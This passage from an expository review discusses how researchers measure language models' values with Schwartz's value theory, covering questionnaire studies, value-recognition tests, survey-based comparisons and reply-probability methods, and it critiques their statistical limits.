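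The remaining differences would also have to exceed the noise in the surveys. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.07 for the 226 Romanians and 0.01 for the 6,867 Americans. Samples also differ in who takes part. About 70% of the Chinese respondents whose age and gender Wang and colleagues list were 20 or younger. Wang and colleagues also describe earlier work by Heim and colleagues, who found that five of six older Chinese samples fitted the theory rather poorly, while a new sample of 10,652 university students confirmed the circle. Heim and colleagues suspected that the older samples were too small. A model can't be expected to match Chinese survey results more closely than two samples from China match each other. Researchers could check that match first, because Schwartz and Cieciuch's data include another 1,201 Chinese respondents.

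The language of the items also matters, but Pellert and colleagues embedded only the English items and list multilingual tests as future work. A fair comparison with China would use the text that Chinese respondents read. Wang and colleagues had specialists translate the questionnaire. Others revised it and translated it back into English, and Schwartz approved the final version. If a model's Chinese embeddings matched the Chinese map more closely than its English embeddings did, the language of the items would likely explain the difference. If they didn't, the reason might be that the model handles Chinese less well than English.

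A study of countries needs a geographic baseline, because neighbouring countries tend to be similar in many ways. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares the distances between 43 countries inside three language models with the distances between those countries' answers to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The rank correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54. Geographic distance alone reached 0.25, and a measure of whether two countries are in different world regions reached 0.28, so the weakest model result was no better than the region baseline.

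### Recognising a value in a text

Before a model can act on a value in a conversation, it has to recognize that the value is at stake. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values. They asked 21 chat models to name the value that each text most clearly expressed and two alternatives. One model often gave unusable output. The other 20 named the expected value for 68.3% of the texts and included it among their three answers for 89.2%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, named it for 85.9%.

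When a model chose the wrong value, it chose a neighbour of the right one on the value circle 50.9% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues calculated that this figure would be 24.4% if errors depended only on which labels each model overuses. Values on the opposite side of the circle accounted for 6.4% of errors, compared with an expected 10.8%. Chat models' mistakes thus reflect some of the value structure, even though the models did not rate anything.

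Some confusions went mainly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. One Qwen model built for programming labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. A symmetric table of similarities, like the one behind a value map, can't show such a one-way error because it records only how close two values are.

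People find the task difficult too. Two annotators labelled each text independently and chose the same value 62.4% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the expected label 78.1% of the time, more often than the models did on average, but they had definitions and examples, while the models saw only the names of the values. However, the expected labels came from two other language models, and Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which those two agreed, which probably favoured texts that language models find easy.

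A model can recognize a value in a text without sharing that value. For example, it can label a boast about controlling other people as power and then generate an argument against it. Chetvergov and colleagues asked which value a text expresses, regardless of the model's preferences or whether the situation is morally acceptable.

### What chat models answer when asked

The August 2023 study, *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, gave the PVQ-RR to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All four rated universalism as more important than the median human group did, and power, achievement and face as less important. The researchers then presented two dilemmas from mental health care, one between universalism and power and the other between self-direction and tradition. Each model answered each dilemma ten times, and all 80 answers favoured universalism or self-direction.

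The researchers took this as evidence that the questionnaire scores predict the models' choices. The evidence is limited because they chose the dilemmas to match the largest differences between the models and people, and because the answers didn't vary. If every model always makes the same choice, a study can't show that a model with a higher score is more likely to make it.

The value structure in these answers was also less human-like than the priorities might suggest. Across the 40 completed questionnaires, conformity and tradition correlated at 0.62, as the theory predicts. But security and conformity correlated at −0.46, and self-direction and stimulation at −0.47, although the theory treats both pairs as neighbours. With only four models, these correlations largely reflect how those particular models differ. The researchers also warn that the models do not have human-like values.

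In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) studied priorities and structure separately. They gave the PVQ-RR to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1, all now several generations old. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four told the model to answer as someone with a given name, as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as someone who holds a particular value. This last prompt, called a value anchor, could describe someone who obeys all rules and laws.

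Rozen and colleagues drew a value map from the answers to each prompt and measured its misfit, or distance from the human map. A misfit of 0 means the maps are identical.

| Prompt | Misfit with the human map, across models and settings |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Names | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Invented character | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

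With value anchors, the correlation between the models' maps and the human map was 0.87 to 0.95. For most models and prompts, the average ranking of the values was also similar to the human one. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was an exception. It ranked conformity–rules first and benevolence–caring 18th, while people ranked them 16th and first.

The poor maps from the basic prompt are weak evidence that a model lacks Schwartz's value structure. The model's answers to that prompt hardly varied, so their correlations mostly reflected small random changes. One person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times would not produce the value circle either, because the circle comes from differences between people.

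Value anchors supply the missing differences. Rozen and colleagues found that a model gave the highest ratings to the anchored value, similar ratings to its neighbours, and lower ratings to more distant values. The 300 sessions therefore contained many different rankings, some of them opposites, and together they produced a single map. A model can give such ratings without favouring any of the 19 values itself. It needs to judge which descriptions fit the person in the prompt, which may take little more than the similarity judgements people made in Coelho and colleagues' studies.

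*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of models' answers. The researchers asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions based on the World Values Survey, in 625 scenarios, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They also scored about 95,000 people from their answers to the survey. In this ten-dimensional space, the closed models they list in detail were on average 0.98 from the human mean, and the open models 0.75, while people were typically 0.53 apart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models have values of their own, concentrated in a narrow "value core" outside the normal human range.

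The distances are evidence that chat models do not answer like an average person. The narrow spread of their answers is harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues compare one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people in a country. A single person who answered repeatedly would also vary less than a country does. Part of their case for a stable core comes from a task in which models predicted the emoji in a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer. This shows a stable habit, but one with no clear connection to what matters in life.

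The scores also changed with the situation described in the prompt. Scenarios about social norms changed eight of the ten values significantly, and scenarios about hierarchy changed six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily. Universalism and benevolence hardly changed, so they are better candidates for stable priorities than the other three, at least in how models answer questions.

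### Similar averages, different structure

The two invented models at the start had the same structure and opposite priorities. Similar priorities also occur with different structures. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four open models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and measured how far each model's average answers were from those of people in a country. He also computed the correlations between all pairs of questions, across sessions for the models and across respondents for people, and called the difference between the two correlation tables the self-correlation distance.

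| Groups compared | Difference in average answers | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (reasoning before each answer) and Americans | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 (reasoning before each answer) and Americans | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| People in two different countries, full range | 0.009 to 0.069 (0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries) | 0.64 to 0.95 |

Mistral's average answers were as close to Americans' as another Western country's would be, but the pattern of correlations among its answers was further from Americans' than any two human populations' patterns were from each other. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's were, especially on social and political questions. Across all the models and settings, a closer match in average answers tended to accompany a worse match in the pattern of correlations (the two distances had a correlation of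 −0.39).

Some of this rigidity may come from the procedure. Each session was a single conversation, so a model's earlier answers were part of its input and could make its later answers more consistent. Libovický also treats sessions as if they were different respondents, which raises the same problem as when Rozen and colleagues repeated the basic prompt. Even so, the result suggests that reporting only average answers can mislead, since the same average can come from a varied population or from one stereotyped respondent.

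### From answers to conduct

Researchers can usually assume some connection between people's survey answers and their behaviour. Libovický points out that this connection is not guaranteed for language models. A model might generate arguments for a value when asked about it and then generate texts that reflect a different one.

*Value Portrait* uses questions closer to those users ask. Han and colleagues collected 104 questions from conversations with chatbots, an online forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five different replies to each. About 46 people rated each reply for similarity to their own thoughts and completed a short Schwartz questionnaire. The researchers used these answers, rather than a reader's impression of which value a text expresses, to link replies to values. When they tested a sample of texts from two older datasets in the same way, the results supported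 only 5% of the original labels in one and 10% in the other.

*Value Portrait* then asked 44 models how similar each reply was to their "own thoughts". Most gave high scores to benevolence, security and self-direction, and low scores to power, achievement and tradition. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, stimulation came first for nine of the 12 closed models listed, and most of these models were closest to a group of people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The two studies tested different sets of models, but such a large disagreement suggests that a model's priorities depend heavily on how researchers measure them. The replies in *Value Portrait* are realistic, but rating them is still a form of self-report.

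Song and colleagues used the same replies to measure something closer to how models behave. They computed the probability that each of eight open models assigned to each reply, given the user's question. They then averaged the log probabilities for each value, ranked the values, and compared this ranking with the one from questionnaires.

| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
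| PVQ-40 and the shorter PVQ-21 | 0.74 |
| PVQ-40 and reply probabilities | 0.31 |
| PVQ-21 and reply probabilities | 0.28 |

The two questionnaires agreed with each other far better than either agreed with the reply probabilities. Agreement between the PVQ-40 and reply probabilities ranged from −0.08 in one Qwen model to 0.72 in another. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower by reply probability than on the PVQ-40.

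The links between replies and values are noisy, which may explain some of the gap. From the 5,200 combinations of 520 replies and ten values, Song and colleagues used 286 with positive correlations of at least 0.3. With 46 raters per reply, chance alone would produce about 110. But the links can't be entirely noise, because when the researchers estimated them from some of the participants and tested them on the others, people preferred the replies that matched their questionnaire scores.

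A more serious problem is that the score doesn't compare a reply with the other replies to the same question. Suppose a model gives a benevolent reply a log-probability of −100 and the alternatives an average of −110, so it favours the benevolent reply. On another question, it gives a power-related reply −80 and the alternatives an average of −70, so it disfavours the power-related reply. The method still scores power higher than benevolence, because replies to the second question are easier to predict. Song and colleagues found that the gap remains after adjusting for reply length, but this adjustment doesn't remove differences between questions. Subtracting the average log-probability of the five replies to each question would remove them.

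The same problem affects the finding that models show no consistency across replies. In the PVQ-40, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variance in a model's ratings, compared with 23% for randomly assigned values. It explained about 4% of the variance in reply probabilities, no more than chance. Some of the variance in reply probabilities must come from how predictable the questions are, so a modest consistency could have gone unnoticed.

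This objection applies less to other results in the study, because they compare a model with itself on the same replies. Song and colleagues told models to answer as a man or a woman, as young or old, as left-wing or right-wing, or as someone with or without a university degree. They then compared the changes in value scores with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. The models' questionnaire answers matched the human differences much better than their reply probabilities did. On a scale from −1 to 1, changes in PVQ-40 scores agreed with the human differences at 0.60 on average, while changes in reply probabilities agreed at −0.03.

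A similar split appeared after models were trained to follow instructions. In four pairs of models from before and after this training, questionnaire scores for socially desirable values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores based on reply probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. One likely reason is that questionnaire items are easy to recognise. The models could usually tell which value a PVQ-40 item measures, but almost never which value people's ratings had linked to a reply. After training, a model's ratings also depended more on the value an item measures, but not when the researchers had reworded the items to make the value less obvious.

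These findings support Song and colleagues' warning against using questionnaire scores alone to predict how a model will treat its users. But they do not show that the reply probabilities reveal a model's true values. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, so a model may assign a reply a low probability because of its wording, even if it favours the advice. Song and colleagues describe their measure as a step between questionnaires and free writing, and suggest analysing free writing next.

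### What would count as evidence

Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences that shows in its judgements across diverse contexts. This definition is testable and does not require a model to have feelings or a sense of self. To support the claim that a model holds values in this sense, researchers would first need to find the same ranking of values with paraphrased questions, in several languages, and with prompts that do not assign a role.

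The ranking would then have to predict what the model does. Researchers could record how each model ranks the values, predict its choices, and then give it tasks that put two values in conflict without mentioning values. A model might have to divide a school's budget between prizes for the best pupils and help for the weakest, or draft advice for someone whose family opposes their move abroad. People who don't know which model produced a result would judge which value it favours. The tasks should include free writing and, for models that can use tools, actions with consequences.

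Such a study would need many models with different priorities. With eight models, a correlation between ratings and conduct must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 44 models, about 0.30 is enough, though models from the same developer are not fully independent.

Researchers would also have to separate a model's values from its instructions. If a developer uses a hidden prompt to request cautious advice, the model may favour security only while that prompt is present. Testing the model with the prompt, without it, and with opposite instructions would show how much of the preference remains.

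Changing the model internally could provide the most direct evidence. Suppose strengthening a direction for tradition raised a model's tradition ratings and made its advice more traditional, and weakening the direction had the opposite effects. The ratings and the advice would then probably share a cause inside the model. Abootorabi and colleagues' steering tests measured choices between prepared answers, so researchers would need to extend them to free writing and actions.
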